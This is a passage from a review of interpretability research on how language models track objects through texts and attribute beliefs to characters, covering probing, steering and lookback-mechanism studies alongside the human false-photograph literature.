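Removing an object is harder to study because the model succeeds by leaving that object out of its answer. Tang and colleagues measured how an object's score changed when they added a sentence such as "Remove the jar from Box 2" to a text. The scores of most objects in the text went up, but the jar's rose much less, so it fell in the ranking of possible answers. This also happened, to a lesser extent, when the question was about a different box.

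The researchers suspected that the model marks the jar as removed. Probes could read whether an object had been removed from a particular box, both at the word "jar" and at the box number. To find out which signal the model uses, they erased each in turn. Erasing the signal at "jar" made the model list the jar again, but erasing it at the box number had no effect. So the mark that affects the answer seems to mean "the jar is gone" rather than "the jar is no longer in Box 2".

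In the original boxes task this shortcut works, because each object exists only once and never comes back after its removal. Tang and colleagues therefore wrote 300 texts for each of three situations in which it should fail:

- **Removal from the wrong box.** The hat is in Box 3, the text says to remove the hat from Box 0, and the question is about Box 3.
- **Two objects of the same kind.** There is a pill in Box 0 and another in Box 3. The text removes the one in Box 0 and asks about Box 3.
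- **An object that returns.** The text removes the peach from Box 1, puts it in Box 0 and asks about Box 0.

The table shows how often the models wrongly left out the object and, in those cases, how often erasing the mark in one layer brought the object back.

| | CodeLlama-13B: left out | Llama-3.1-70B: left out | CodeLlama-13B: brought back | Llama-3.1-70B: brought back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong box | 84% | 49% | 66% | 59% |
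| Same kind | 56% | 27% | 73% | 74% |
| Returns | 62% | 1% | 24% | 50% |

An analysis of activations predicted errors that the standard test had missed, which is impressive. The two pills are the most convincing case. A person told to remove a hat from a box that doesn't contain it might also assume the writer meant the other box. Llama-3.1-70B almost never lost track of the peach that was put back, so it must have some way to override the mark or take the order of events into account. Tang and colleagues also failed to find the complete circuit for removal, so the mark may be only part of the mechanism.

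### Models that do combine changes

Transformers can learn to combine a sequence of changes when a task requires it. *(How) Do Language Models Track State?* (Li, Guo and Andreas, 2025) studied models trained to follow permutations, which are rearrangements of a fixed set of items. For example, if someone takes three cups in a row and swaps the first two, then the last two, then the first two again, the first and third cups will have traded places.

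A network can work this out without going through the swaps one at a time, because the grouping doesn't matter:

$$(a \circ b) \circ (c \circ d) = ((a \circ b) \circ c) \circ d$$

A transformer can combine neighbouring changes in pairs, then combine the results in pairs, so that eight changes need only three rounds. Li, Guo and Andreas found models that use an associative method like this. Other models first compute the parity of the permutation (whether it amounts to an even or odd number of swaps), then work out the rest of the arrangement separately. For three cups, knowing the parity reduces the six possible arrangements to three.

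Tang and colleagues suggest that their models behaved differently because the boxes texts name every object that moves. A model asked about Box 6 can find "guitar" next to "Box 6" and copy it, whereas an instruction to swap cups 1 and 2 doesn't name the objects under them. Research on formal languages makes a similar distinction. *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* (2026) treats a sequence of operations as a composition like the one above, and puts problems that retrieval can solve in a separate class. A broader class includes problems that require counting in cycles, such as telling whether a count is odd or even.

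Training is another likely reason. The permutation models were trained specifically to combine changes, and each position in the sequence came to hold information about the arrangement so far. A general language model is trained on many texts in which nobody asks what most of the boxes contain. The game-trained networks fit this explanation too, because an Othello network has to predict a legal move at every token. Whether a move is legal depends on discs all over the board, so the network needs the state of the board after every move.

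### One swap without naming the objects

Oh and Demberg (2026), in *A retrieval conditioned rebinding circuit for dynamic entity tracking*, tested a case between these two. In their texts, Box R contains a rabbit, Box S a sock and Box T a toy. The model then reads an instruction to swap the items of boxes R and S, which doesn't name the items, and has to answer what Box R contains. If models can do without a running table only when the text names the objects, the model should update its record of both boxes here.

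It mostly didn't. In Gemma-2-9B, information about the sock travelled directly from its first mention to the final token, instead of through an updated record of Box R. Information about the boxes travelled through the swap sentence. Oh and Demberg conclude that the model leaves the original links in place and changes which one it follows when it reaches the question. They call this rebinding. If the text has swapped the boxes with tags $i$ and $j$, the model replaces the tag of the box in the question as follows, then looks for the object with the resulting tag:

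$$\rho(i) = j, \qquad \rho(j) = i, \qquad \rho(k) = k \ \text{ for every other box}$$

For Box R this gives the tag of Box S, which leads to the sock.

A second intervention supports this. Oh and Demberg copied activations from a text with different contents, either at the end of the swap sentence or at the point where the answer begins. The first copy mainly affected the answer about the box in the question, while the second had a stronger effect for all three boxes. The model had therefore registered the swap before the question but had not yet computed a complete new arrangement.

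The circuit in Gemma-2-9B consists of 38 of the model's 672 attention heads. On its own it scores 89%, compared with 100% for the full model and 34% for random sets of heads. One group of heads in the circuit determines where the model attends. When the researchers gave these heads the attention pattern from a text that required a different location, the model's preference shifted strongly towards the object at that location in the original text. In Gemma models, the heads match a tag in the query with one in the key, whereas in Llama models the keys carry most of the information.

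Redirecting the search once is enough for a single swap, but a chain of swaps is harder. If the text next swaps boxes S and T and asks about Box T, the model has to go from T to S and then from S to R to find the rabbit, and the second step depends on the first. Oh and Demberg added an extra swap as a distraction and got consistent results, but they leave multiple swaps to future work. Testing longer chains would show whether general language models start to combine changes, as the permutation models do, or fail.

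### What retrieval on demand means for belief

In the two models tested most closely, following objects through a text seems to consist mainly of retrieving the relevant facts when a question requires them. If a model learns only this from prediction, anyone who wants to reduce belief attribution to state tracking has to reduce it to retrieval. The larger table still correctly describes the right answers, but probably not what the model stores.

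The same answers follow from a search through past events. Let event $s$ give object $o_s$ the value $v_s$, and count the opening description as the first events. Then

$$W_t(o) = v_{s^*}, \quad s^* = \max\{s \le t : o_s = o\}$$

$$B_t(c,o) = v_{s^*}, \quad s^* = \max\{s \le t : o_s = o \text{ and } c \text{ perceives event } s\}$$

The first line finds the last event that changed the object, and the second finds the last such event that the character perceived. When Tom moves the keys to the bowl while Nadia is out, the search for the keys' real location stops at his move. The search for Nadia's belief skips that move and returns "drawer". A model that works this way still needs a way to determine who perceived each event, either by marking it while reading or by working it out when the question comes. The lookback study examined how one model does this.

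Retrieval also changes what the weak claim means. Belief attribution would need the record of events as input, but not a complete representation of the current situation. A model could then answer correctly about Nadia while getting the real location wrong. GPT-3 and Flan-T5, which mostly repeated what a box contained at the start, would output "drawer" for both questions, and would get the belief question right because they had failed to track the change.

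These findings concern what a model computes internally while reading a text once. A model that writes out its reasoning before answering can list the contents of every box after each operation. Tang and colleagues suggest that this helps because each step then covers a shorter stretch of text, over which the marks stay strong.

Their analysis of removal also leads to a prediction about belief. Suppose Tom takes the keys out of the drawer while Nadia is away, and a model has to complete "Nadia thinks the drawer contains the". A mark that means "the keys are gone" would make "keys" less likely even though Nadia didn't see Tom take them. Tang and colleagues could not test this because their texts have no characters. If erasing the mark corrected such errors, it would show that a state-tracking mechanism can make answers about belief worse.

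## Stories with two characters: the lookback mechanism

In the lookback study, Prakash and colleagues traced how a language model retrieves the right character's version of the facts in very simple stories. Earlier researchers had used probes to look for characters' beliefs, then tried to change the models' answers by altering activations.

### Reading and steering a character's belief

Zhu, Zhang and Wang (2024), in *Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others*, used stories from the BigToM test set. In one story, a barista named Noor fills a pitcher with oat milk, and a coworker swaps it for almond milk. Noor sees the swap in one version and misses it in the other. They added a statement such as "The milk pitcher contains almond milk" and ran the text through Mistral-7B-Instruct. For each attention head, they trained one linear probe to predict whether the statement was true and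 another to predict whether Noor would think it was true.

Many heads carried information about whether the statement was true. Linear probes on most heads did no better than guessing at Noor's view, but those on a group of heads in the middle layers were more than 80% accurate. Noor accepts the statement if it is true and she saw the swap, or if it is false and she missed the swap. As with the colours of the Othello discs, a linear probe can't compute this from the two separate facts. It could get at most three of the four combinations right, or 75%. The heads had therefore probably combined the facts already, although 80% is not far above that limit.

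To test whether the model uses this information, Zhu and colleagues added a vector to the output of the most informative heads:

$$x' = x + \alpha\sigma\theta$$

Here $\theta$ is the direction a probe associates with a false statement that the character believes, $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the head's activations along that direction, and $\alpha$ sets the strength. The table shows the percentage of BigToM belief questions answered correctly. The last column counts stories for which the model got both versions right.

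| Model | Character saw the change | Character missed it | Both versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 95 | 33 | 31 |
| Mistral-7B, steered | 85 | 66 | 58 |
| DeepSeek-7B | 73 | 47 | 37 |
| DeepSeek-7B, steered | 63 | 74 | 38 |

Random vectors had almost no effect. In DeepSeek, however, steering seems mainly to have pushed the model towards the answer that differs from reality, which helps in one version and hurts in the other. The same push could explain Mistral's improvement on both versions, but only if Mistral already gave that answer more probability when the character had missed the change. In that case, Mistral could already distinguish the two versions before steering, and steering corrected a bias towards the answer that matches reality.

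*Brittle Minds, Fixable Activations* (Bortoletto, Ruhdorfer and colleagues, 2025) extended the probing to 12 models from the Llama-2 and Pythia families, using the residual stream instead of single heads. Probes for the true state reached 95% even in a Pythia model with 70 million parameters. A model that small is unlikely to have followed the story, so the probe may have relied on a simple cue, such as which milk the text mentioned last. Probes for the character's view reached only about 80% in Llama-2-13B and 60% in Pythia-12B. Fine-tuning as a chat assistant raised the figure by up to 29 points in Llama-2-7B.

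Bortoletto and colleagues also trained probes on randomly shuffled labels. These performed at chance, so the original probes weren't simply memorising their training data. The original probes could still have relied on cues in the stories, because shuffling the labels also breaks the link between the labels and those cues. Accuracy for the character's view generally fell when the researchers put ten random tokens before the statement or specified that it referred to the end of the story, while accuracy for the true state stayed at around 95% or above.

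Their steering method worked better than Zhu and colleagues' method. They averaged the difference between a model's activations on right and wrong completions of the same stories, then added this vector while the model answered. This raised Llama-2-13B-chat's score from 47% to 91% on both versions of the belief questions. The same vector raised its score from 31% to 87% on a harder task, in which the model has to infer a belief from a character's actions. But it also improved answers to control stories in which nothing relevant changed, so the vector may partly represent whether a completion fits the story rather than anything about beliefs.

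*From Black Boxes to Transparent Minds* (2025) found that probes could also decode characters' beliefs from attention heads in a model that takes video as input. None of these studies shows how a model computes a character's belief from the events in a story, which the lookback study aimed to explain.

### The CausalToM stories

Prakash and colleagues needed stories in which they could change one detail without making the rest incoherent, so they wrote their own set, CausalToM. In the standard example, Bob and Carla work in a busy restaurant. Bob fills an opaque bottle with beer, then Carla fills an opaque cup with coffee. The model has to answer what Bob or Carla believes is in the bottle or the cup.

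The stories come in two settings. In the first, the text doesn't mention whether the characters can see each other, and the model should assume that they can't. In the second, two more sentences state that Bob can observe Carla's actions but Carla cannot observe Bob's, or some other combination. The right answers for this example are:

| Question | No visibility stated | Bob can observe Carla |
|---|---|---|
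| What does Bob believe the bottle contains? | beer | beer |
| What does Bob believe the cup contains? | unknown | coffee |
| What does Carla believe the cup contains? | coffee | coffee |
| What does Carla believe the bottle contains? | unknown | unknown |

The stories in the table test whether a model can track who knows what, which Nadia's story also requires. Each container is filled only once, so a character either knows what is in it or doesn't, and no character has a false belief.

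The prompt also states that characters have beliefs only about actions they perform or can observe, and that the model should answer "unknown" otherwise. This rule is the perception condition from the belief table, so a correct answer doesn't show that a model learned the condition from predicting text.

Even with these instructions, only three of the 15 models that Prakash and colleagues tested scored above 80% both with and without visibility statements. Llama-3-70B-Instruct scored 95% without them and 92% with them, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct scored 96% and 91%, and Llama-3.1-405B-Instruct scored 88% and 97%. The visibility statements made the task harder for the other 12 models, often substantially. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, for example, fell from 72% to 31%.

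### Pointers, addresses and payloads

Prakash and colleagues propose that the successful models use a pattern they call a lookback. The model copies one piece of reference information to two places in the text: an earlier token, where the copy is called the address and sits next to useful content called the payload, and a later token, where the copy is called the pointer. An attention head can then match the pointer with the address and bring the payload forward.

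In terms of attention, the pointer is in the query and the address is in the key. With $r_t$ as the residual stream at the later token $t$ and $r_s$ as the residual stream at the earlier token $s$, the attention from $t$ to $s$ is proportional to

$$\exp\left(\frac{(W_Q r_t)\cdot(W_K r_s)}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)$$

where $W_Q$ and $W_K$ are the head's learned matrices and $d_k$ is the length of the query and key vectors. The two copies don't have to be identical. They only need a high dot product after the head has transformed them.

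The reference information in these stories consists of ordering identifiers, the marks for "first" and "second" that also appear in texts about boxes. Bob, the bottle and the beer are each the first of their kind, while Carla, the cup and the coffee are each the second. While reading the story, the model stores the following at the two drinks:

| Token | Address | Payload |
|---|---|---|
| beer | first character, first object | first drink |
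| coffee | second character, second object | second drink |

Suppose the question is what Carla believes the cup contains. The model copies the marks for Carla and the cup from the question to the final token, where they form the pointer "second character, second object". This pointer matches the address at "coffee", and the model retrieves the payload "second drink". Prakash and colleagues call this step the binding lookback.

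The model now has the drink's place in the order but not the drink itself. In the next step, the answer lookback, "second drink" becomes the pointer. It matches the same mark at "coffee", where the payload is now the word itself, and the model outputs "coffee". If the question is instead what Bob believes the cup contains, the pointer is "first character, second object", which matches neither address, so the answer should be "unknown".

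Like an entry in the belief table, the address has one key for the character and one for the object. However, the model seems to store entries only for the two character-object pairs that the story links directly.

### Swapping marks and words

Prakash and colleagues tested each step with interchange interventions. For each test, they used 80 pairs of stories that the model answered correctly and repeated the intervention at every layer. The layer numbers below are for Llama-3-70B-Instruct, which has 80 layers.

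For the answer lookback, the original story had Bob filling the bottle with beer and Carla filling the cup with coffee, and the right answer was "coffee". In the second story, Carla and the cup came first, the drinks were different, and the right answer was "tea". The researchers copied the activation at the final token of the second story into the first. There were three possible outcomes:

- If the activation held the word for the answer, the model should output "tea".
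- If it held the names "Carla" and "cup", the answer should stay "coffee".
- If it held the mark for "first", the model should output "beer", which is not the right answer to either question.

Making the swap between layers 34 and 52 consistently led the model to output "beer". Making it after layer 56 led the model to output "tea" in all 80 cases. The final token therefore encodes a position in the order for many layers before it encodes a word, and the answer lookback appears to happen between layers 52 and 56.

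To find the addresses, they used a second story with the same characters, containers and drinks but with the two sentences in reverse order. They replaced the activation at each drink with the activation at the same drink in the second story. The words stayed the same, but "beer" now had the marks for "second" and "coffee" had those for "first". A question whose answer had been "coffee" should now lead to "beer", and it did so most reliably when they replaced activations between layers 33 and 38.

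The researchers also tested where the marks come from. Swapping the marks at the characters and containers in the story should not change the answer, because the pointer and the address both come from these marks and would still match. But if the researchers hold the activations at the drinks fixed, only the pointer changes, and the model should name the other drink. Both predictions held, the second between layers 20 and 34. A model that simply associated "Carla" with "coffee" would not behave this way.

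The researchers also changed only the mark for the character in the question. The model's answer then changed from "unknown" to the name of a drink, as though the question had been about the other character. The character's mark therefore helps determine which fact the model retrieves, separately from the container's mark.

Prakash and colleagues ran the main tests on whole activations and on subspaces, and the results for the answer lookback were similar. To find a subspace, they computed a fixed set of directions from 500 samples, then trained a mask to select some of them. This leaves less freedom to fit the desired answers than training a rotation does.

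The evidence for two separate lookbacks is less direct than the evidence for the marks. In every story, the first character fills the first container with the first drink, so a pointer to the "first drink" and one to the "first character and first object" would lead to the same answer after most of these swaps. The case for two steps depends mainly on the layers at which the swaps work. Stories that mention the drinks in a different order from the characters would distinguish the two kinds of mark.

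### When one character can see the other

If Bob can observe Carla, he should also know that the cup contains coffee. But the address at "coffee" contains only Carla's mark. The sentence about what Bob can observe comes after the events, so a forward-only model can't go back and add Bob's.

Prakash and colleagues propose that the model uses a third lookback. At the sentence that describes what Bob can observe, the model forms a mark for the relation between the two characters, which they call a visibility ID. One copy stays there as an address, and another goes to the question and answer tokens as a pointer. The model then retrieves a payload that lets it answer as though Bob knew what Carla had done.

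To test this, they copied activations from a story in which one character could observe the other into a story in which that character couldn't. The answer should change from "unknown" to the drink the character would have seen. Copying only the activations at the visibility sentence changed the answer this way between layers 10 and 23, and copying only those at the question and answer tokens did so after layer 31. Between layers 24 and 31, neither worked alone. Copying both worked from layer 10 onward.

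Prakash and colleagues explain the gap by proposing that a swap in only one place leaves the pointer and address mismatched. This is plausible, but the success of the combined swap supports it only weakly, because replacing the activations everywhere the information might be should change the answer under almost any mechanism. The gap itself is more informative, but it could also appear if several heads moved the information gradually, so that for a few layers neither place held enough of it.

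The researchers didn't establish what the payload is. They blocked attention from the second visibility sentence to earlier sentences, then restored it one layer at a time. Accuracy remained low even when they restored attention after layer 15, by which time the characters' marks should have been in place. The model therefore seems to collect something else from the story at that sentence, and the researchers' best guess is the observed character's mark. If so, the model answers the question about Bob and the cup by looking up what Carla put in it.

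This method would be efficient, but it would fail in some stories. Suppose Bob watches Carla fill the cup with coffee and then leaves, and Carla replaces the coffee with tea. Bob still thinks the cup contains coffee, but looking up Carla's knowledge would give "tea". The model would need to record which of Carla's actions Bob saw, not just that he could see her. CausalToM has no stories in which a character misses a change like this, although false-belief tasks require them.

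The visibility lookback may also depend partly on sentence order. If a story began by stating that Bob could see everything Carla did, the model could add his mark to the address at "coffee" when it processed that word, and it might then not need a third lookback. Nadia's story follows this order, since the reader learns that she has gone out before learning that Tom moves the keys.

### Checks on BigToM and other models

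The BigToM stories are more varied and include real false beliefs, such as Noor's when she misses the swap. Prakash and colleagues repeated some of the tests on them with the 70B model. In one, they copied the final token from a story about a thrilling plot, where the right answer was the first of two possible states, into Noor's story, where it was the second, "almond milk". In the middle layers the model then output "oat milk", the first state in Noor's story. The layers were similar for both sets of stories:

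| Activations copied | CausalToM | BigToM |
|---|---|---|
| Final token, changes which place in the order the model uses | 34–52 | 33–51 |
| Final token, transfers the word itself | after 56 | after 59 |
| Visibility sentence only | 10–23 | up to 17 |
| Question only (question and answer in CausalToM) | after 31 | after 26 |

The results in the last two rows extend the account to false beliefs, at least in part. They come from swaps between versions of a story in which a character saw the change and versions in which the character missed it. The swaps made the model give the answer for the other version. Prakash and colleagues call the evidence preliminary because BigToM's structure kept them from repeating every test.

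They also found that the subspaces for the same kind of mark differed considerably between the two sets of stories. The model seems to follow a similar procedure in both but store the information in different directions. Erasing a subspace found with CausalToM might therefore fail to remove belief attribution in other stories.

The tests on whole activations gave the same pattern in Llama-3.1-405B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. With three characters, three containers and three drinks, all three models could still do the task without visibility statements, and Qwen used the same binding and answer lookbacks. None could do it consistently with visibility statements. Keeping track of who saw whom therefore seems to be the weakest part of the mechanism. The successful tests also used very short lists, and models rely less on order in longer lists.

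### Comparison with the circuit for boxes

The binding and answer lookbacks closely resemble the circuit that Prakash and colleagues found earlier for objects in boxes. The table compares the two step by step.

| Step | Objects in boxes (Llama 7B) | Two characters (Llama-3-70B) |
|---|---|---|
| Keys in the question | box label | character and container |
| Stored while reading | information about the sentence, at the first mention of the label | marks for the character, container and drink, at the drink |
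| First retrieval | from the label in the question to its first mention | from the final token to the drink |
| Result of the first retrieval | the object's position | the drink's place in the order |
| Second retrieval | from the final token to the object | from the final token to the drink |
| Who saw what | no counterpart | visibility lookback |

In both cases the model first finds a position, then fetches a word directly from where the story mentions it. The main difference in the first five rows is that a belief question has one more key, the character. The first retrieval also starts and ends at different tokens, perhaps because the box label occurs in both the description and the question, or because the models differ.

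Tasks that don't involve beliefs can also require the extra key. For example, a model would need two keys to track which courier delivered which parcel to which house. "What does Bob believe the bottle contains?" has the same answer as "What did Bob put in the bottle?", and a model could answer both by retrieving the drink linked to Bob and the bottle. Without visibility statements, CausalToM is therefore close to an entity-tracking task with an "unknown" option.

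The visibility lookback is different because nothing in the boxes task determines whose record to use. The most similar circuit is the one Oh and Demberg found for swapped boxes, where an instruction to swap two boxes made the model follow a different link when it reached the question. If the visibility payload is Carla's mark, the model similarly follows Carla's link when asked about Bob. This suggests that even the step that seems most specific to minds could be a form of state tracking, but nobody has identified the payload or compared the two circuits in one model.

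### How far this supports the middle claim

The lookback study makes the middle claim more plausible because it shows that a model can answer simple questions about beliefs with the kind of retrieval it uses for objects. The visibility lookback would be one of the additional components the claim allows for.

However, the two abilities could involve similar steps without sharing components. The boxes circuit is a set of attention heads in a 7-billion-parameter model, whereas the lookback evidence comes from swapping activations in a much larger, later-generation model. The two studies therefore can't show whether any head or subspace is used for both. Even two sets of belief questions may not share their storage, since the subspaces for CausalToM and BigToM differ. A direct test would copy the pointer from a text about boxes into a story about Bob and Carla in the same model. If the model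 then named the drink in the corresponding position, the two tasks would share that part of the mechanism.

CausalToM also has no questions about what the containers really hold, so it can't be used to test the conclusion of *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot* (2026) that answers about belief and reality pass through a shared value slot.

Later evidence suggests that some parts of a model specialise in beliefs. *Mechanist* (2026), which describes an AI system for studying such mechanisms, reports distinct "belief heads" for personal and attributed beliefs in Pythia models, and similar heads in the OLMo model family. As Pythia-1B trained, its ability to handle each kind of belief changed along with the effect of disabling the corresponding heads. The text states these beliefs outright, so the heads may help the model choose between a stated belief and a known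 fact rather than work out what someone saw. The heads would count against the middle claim if disabling them ruined the model's answers about beliefs but not its equally difficult answers about the state of the world.

Prakash and colleagues used only stories the model had answered correctly, so their tests don't show what happens in the roughly 5 to 8% of CausalToM stories it gets wrong. CausalToM also states explicitly who noticed what, whereas a reader of ordinary text has to infer this from doors, distances and distractions. The study therefore covers how a model uses information about what a character saw, but not how it infers that information.

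## Beliefs compared with photographs, paintings, memories and hypotheticals

Suppose someone photographs the open drawer before Tom moves the keys to the bowl. The photograph shows the keys in the drawer, and Nadia, who was out when Tom moved them, still thinks they are there. The photograph and Nadia's belief are both out of date, but only the belief involves a mind. If a language model handles both with the same components, the lookbacks that Prakash and colleagues found in stories about Bob and Carla may not be specific to minds, which the strong claim requires them to be. Psychologists have made this comparison in people since the late 1980s, and recent experiments on language models use their design and share some of its problems.

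### The false-photograph task

In the 1980s several psychologists thought that three-year-olds fail false-belief tasks because they misunderstand the mind. On one account, a young child thinks of the mind as a container for facts from the world, so a person can know a fact or not know it, but can't have a false belief. Zaitchik-Samet (1989), in *On the Preschooler's Problem with the False Belief Task*, pointed out that a child with this problem should have no trouble with photographs, since they don't have minds. She replaced the belief in the standard story with a photograph and kept the rest the same.

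Each child first took a Polaroid picture of a puppet and watched it develop. In the test, Bert photographed Rubber Duckie on a bed, and Ernie then put the duck back in the bathtub. The experimenter held up the photograph with its back to the child and asked where Rubber Duckie was in the picture.

Photographs were no easier than beliefs. The four-year-olds did well on beliefs, but both the three- and four-year-olds scored at chance on photographs. Only the five-year-olds did better. Few of the younger children were guessing, since most got both photograph stories right or both wrong.

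In a second experiment, Zaitchik-Samet asked 27 four-year-olds where the object was now and where it had been when the puppet took the picture. She excluded the one child who didn't answer both questions correctly. The others were right in 72% of their answers about the photograph, compared with 94% of their answers about beliefs. They had followed the events and remembered both places, so state tracking alone wasn't enough to tell them what the photograph showed. To test whether the sequence of steps was too much to follow, she also built a cardboard machine that made no pictures, and she ruled that explanation out. She concluded that young children have trouble with representations in general.

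The published version, by Deborah Zaitchik, appeared in 1990. *Why Do Children Who Solve False Belief Tasks* reports that in later studies most three-year-olds failed both tasks and most four-year-olds passed both, with slightly better scores on beliefs. So the task first served as evidence against a specialised ability to understand minds, though results from autistic children later supported one.

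### Photographs, maps and signposts

Leslie and Thaiss (1992), in *Domain specificity in conceptual development*, found that autistic children did very poorly on tasks about beliefs but scored at or near the maximum on comparable tasks about pictures. They then compared false beliefs with an incorrect map or diagram. Ordinary four-year-olds did much better on the false belief task than on the map task, while the autistic children did better on the map task. Difficulty alone can't explain this, because the two groups found different tasks harder. Leslie and Thaiss concluded that the concept of belief depends on a specialised mechanism, which autism can damage while leaving the understanding of pictures intact.

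Deaf children who learned to sign late show a similar pattern. However, *Visible Social Interactions Do Not Support the Development of False Belief Understanding* notes that the autistic and deaf children in such studies were at least two years older than the ordinary children who struggle with the photograph task. The older children may have passed it because of their age.

The main dispute is over whether a "false" photograph is false. Leekam (2016) explains in *Social cognitive impairment and autism* that the picture of Rubber Duckie on the bed is a true record of an earlier moment, whereas a false belief misrepresents the present. *Left inferior-parietal lobe activity in perspective tasks* makes the same point with an ice cream van. If Julia thinks the van is at the lake when it is really at the town hall, she and the reader disagree about where it is now. A photograph of the van at the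 pond only shows where it was when the picture was taken, so it doesn't conflict with the reader's view of where it is now.

The difference also shows up in the tables for Nadia's story. A photograph taken at time $\tau$ fixes the place of every visible object at that moment:

$$F(o) = W_{\tau}(o)$$

Nadia's beliefs about the keys and the letter date from different moments, so no single $\tau$ gives both. This doesn't show up when the question is only about the keys, and most tests cover only one object.

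Researchers therefore tried signposts, which are supposed to show how things are now. In the standard version, an arrow points to an ice cream van at the playground, the van drives to the church, and the child has to say where the sign shows the van to be. Leekam reports that ordinary children's scores on the sign and belief tasks were strongly correlated, even after allowing for age and scores on the photograph task. Training on either signs or beliefs could also improve performance on the other, but training didn't carry over between beliefs and photographs.

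Autistic children had trouble with signs too. In one study, autistic ten-year-olds did as badly on a false signal as on a false belief. In another, which needed almost no language, autistic children with verbal ages of four to ten performed like ordinary three- to five-year-olds on both signs and beliefs, although they coped with separate tests of memory and self-control. Leekam takes this as evidence of a general difficulty with representations. Leslie and Thaiss's map result doesn't fit that conclusion well, because a map, like a sign, is normally supposed to show how things are now. The evidence from autism therefore supports a specialised ability less strongly than it seemed to in 1992.

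### Belief stories in the brain scanner

Brain imaging has given the specialised view more support. In *People thinking about thinking people*, Saxe and Kanwisher (2003) scanned adults as they read short stories, using functional magnetic resonance imaging, which tracks brain activity through changes in blood oxygen. In one belief story, John tells Emily that his Ford is a Porsche, and she believes him. In one photograph story, someone photographs an apple on a branch, and the wind blows the apple to the ground before the film develops.

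The temporo-parietal junction, a brain region above and behind the ear, responded more to the belief stories than to the photograph stories. In seven people, Saxe and Kanwisher first located the region with a separate set of stories, then measured its response to the belief and photograph stories. Activity rose 1.6% above the resting level for beliefs and 0.7% for photographs. The belief questions weren't harder, since people answered them slightly faster (2.6 seconds against 2.8). The region also responded more to stories about what someone wanted than to descriptions of what someone looked like, so the presence of a person alone doesn't explain the result.

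Emily's belief is stated outright, and half the questions about beliefs and photographs were about the real situation, so the stronger response to belief stories doesn't depend on working out what a person saw. It also doesn't seem to depend on photographs being true records, because later studies cited by Young (2010) also found a stronger response to beliefs than to false or outdated signs and maps.

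Mitchell argued in *Activity in Right Temporo-Parietal Junction is Not Selective for Theory-of-Mind* that the region isn't reserved for beliefs. The rival explanation is that it is involved in attention, since parts of it also respond when something relevant happens in a person's surroundings. Saxe and Kanwisher had already raised this possibility, suggesting that other people's mental states might be one kind of event that draws attention, or that neighbouring subregions might do different jobs. The region also responded somewhat to the photograph stories, so the scans show a preference for beliefs but not that it handles only beliefs.

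Many researchers have nevertheless taken the human evidence to favour a specialised ability. Leslie (2000) describes a dedicated processor for mental states. The contrast has become a standard tool, and *Common brain areas engaged in false belief reasoning and visual perspective taking* found 15 imaging studies that used it. *On Emergent Social World Models* (Tsvilodub, Klumpp and colleagues, 2026) applies similar localisation methods to language models. But a transformer trained on text need not be organised like a brain, so whether language models have a specialised ability must be investigated separately.

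### One slot for values, separate routers for belief and reality

In *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot* (July 2026), Steele, Wen and Han mainly used texts that give one object two colours. For example, Anna believes the cup is blue, but it is actually red. The model then completes "Anna thinks the cup is", "In fact the cup is" or just "The cup is". The researchers tested models from the Qwen2.5, Mistral and OLMo-2 families, mostly with 7 or 14 billion parameters. They randomised the order of the sentences so that a model couldn't succeed by repeating the last colour. For models without chat training, the prompt began with a few worked examples in different wording.

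Some of Steele, Wen and Han's other texts leave the belief to be inferred. For example, Anna paints the cup blue, Ben paints it red, and Carol sees Anna but not Ben, so Carol should think the cup is blue. The researchers trained an eight-dimensional subspace that changed the model's answer about a stated belief when they swapped it between texts. They then tested that subspace on inferred beliefs, and tested a subspace trained on inferred beliefs on stated ones. In the models without chat training, a subspace trained on one kind of belief had 74 to 97% as much effect on the other kind. In a chat-tuned Qwen model, the subspace trained on stated beliefs had only 47% as much effect on inferred ones. Both kinds of belief thus seem to end up largely in the value slot, though chat training may add something to the inferred kind.

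Stated and inferred beliefs reach the slot differently. When the researchers changed which painter Carol saw, the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model changed its answer about her belief to the other colour in 99% of cases, and two other models did so about as often. When a text stated the belief, adding a sentence about who saw what left the answer unchanged in 95 to 100% of cases. An inferred belief therefore needs an additional step. Steele, Wen and Han identify this step with the visibility lookback, although they didn't locate it in the activations of their own models.

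The slot is not specific to belief or to reality. On the Qwen and Mistral models, a subspace trained to change answers about what Anna thinks kept 89 to 95% of its effect when applied to questions about the cup's real colour. On OLMo-2, the average over both directions was 87%. The result also held when the texts described the object's material instead of its colour.

Something else must then determine which colour the model gives. In simplified form, the answer to a question $q$ is

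$$\text{answer} = v_{f(q)}, \qquad v_{\text{Anna}} = \text{blue}, \quad v_{\text{reality}} = \text{red}$$

where $f(q)$ is the version of the facts that the question asks for. Swapping the slot changes $v$. The part of the activations that sets $f(q)$ is the router, and Steele, Wen and Han found it at the last token of the question.

To test this, they used a second text about a different object and colour, such as one in which somebody believes a bowl is green. The model normally completes "The cup is" with the real colour, red. They copied the router's part of the activations from the bowl text into the model's activations for this sentence. If that part carried a colour, the model should have answered "green", but it answered "blue", which is what Anna believes about the cup. The swap worked in every case, as did the reverse swap, which changed an answer about a belief to the real colour.

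Switching a question to belief takes a different router, or subspace, from switching it to reality. When the researchers used either router for the opposite switch, it recovered less than 30% of the other router's effect, the limit they had set before testing the Mistral and OLMo-2 models. The two subspaces point in nearly unrelated directions. Removing a router instead of swapping it ruins the matching answers too, so the models appear to use these subspaces in normal operation. A router trained on "believes" also worked for "reckons" and "is convinced", so it doesn't depend on a single verb.

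Copying a belief router into a question that already asks about a belief should change nothing, but it disrupted some answers in the Qwen models. Steele, Wen and Han attribute this to slightly unnatural activations. Although the value slot worked the same way for belief and reality in the swaps, the model can still encode the difference there. In almost every layer of a chat-tuned Qwen model, a linear probe on the colour words classified with perfect accuracy whether the colour came from the sentence about belief or the sentence about reality. The model may use this information for something the swaps didn't test.

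When a chat-tuned Qwen model had to say what Anna thinks Ben thinks, it reused the slot for ordinary beliefs, whose subspace kept 90% of its effect. A larger Qwen model used a separate router for the nested belief. Each result comes from a single model.

### Nine kinds of context

A router that selects "what Anna believes" might be specific to minds, or it might also select "what the painting shows". Steele, Wen and Han (2026), in *One mechanism for many mental spaces*, compared nine ways a text can give an object a colour other than its present real one. The text can describe a painting, a belief, a dream, a film, the past, yesterday, a hypothetical situation ("If things were different, the cup would be green"), a possibility or something a person said. A typical text says the cup is blue in reality and green in the painting, then ends "Consider the cup".

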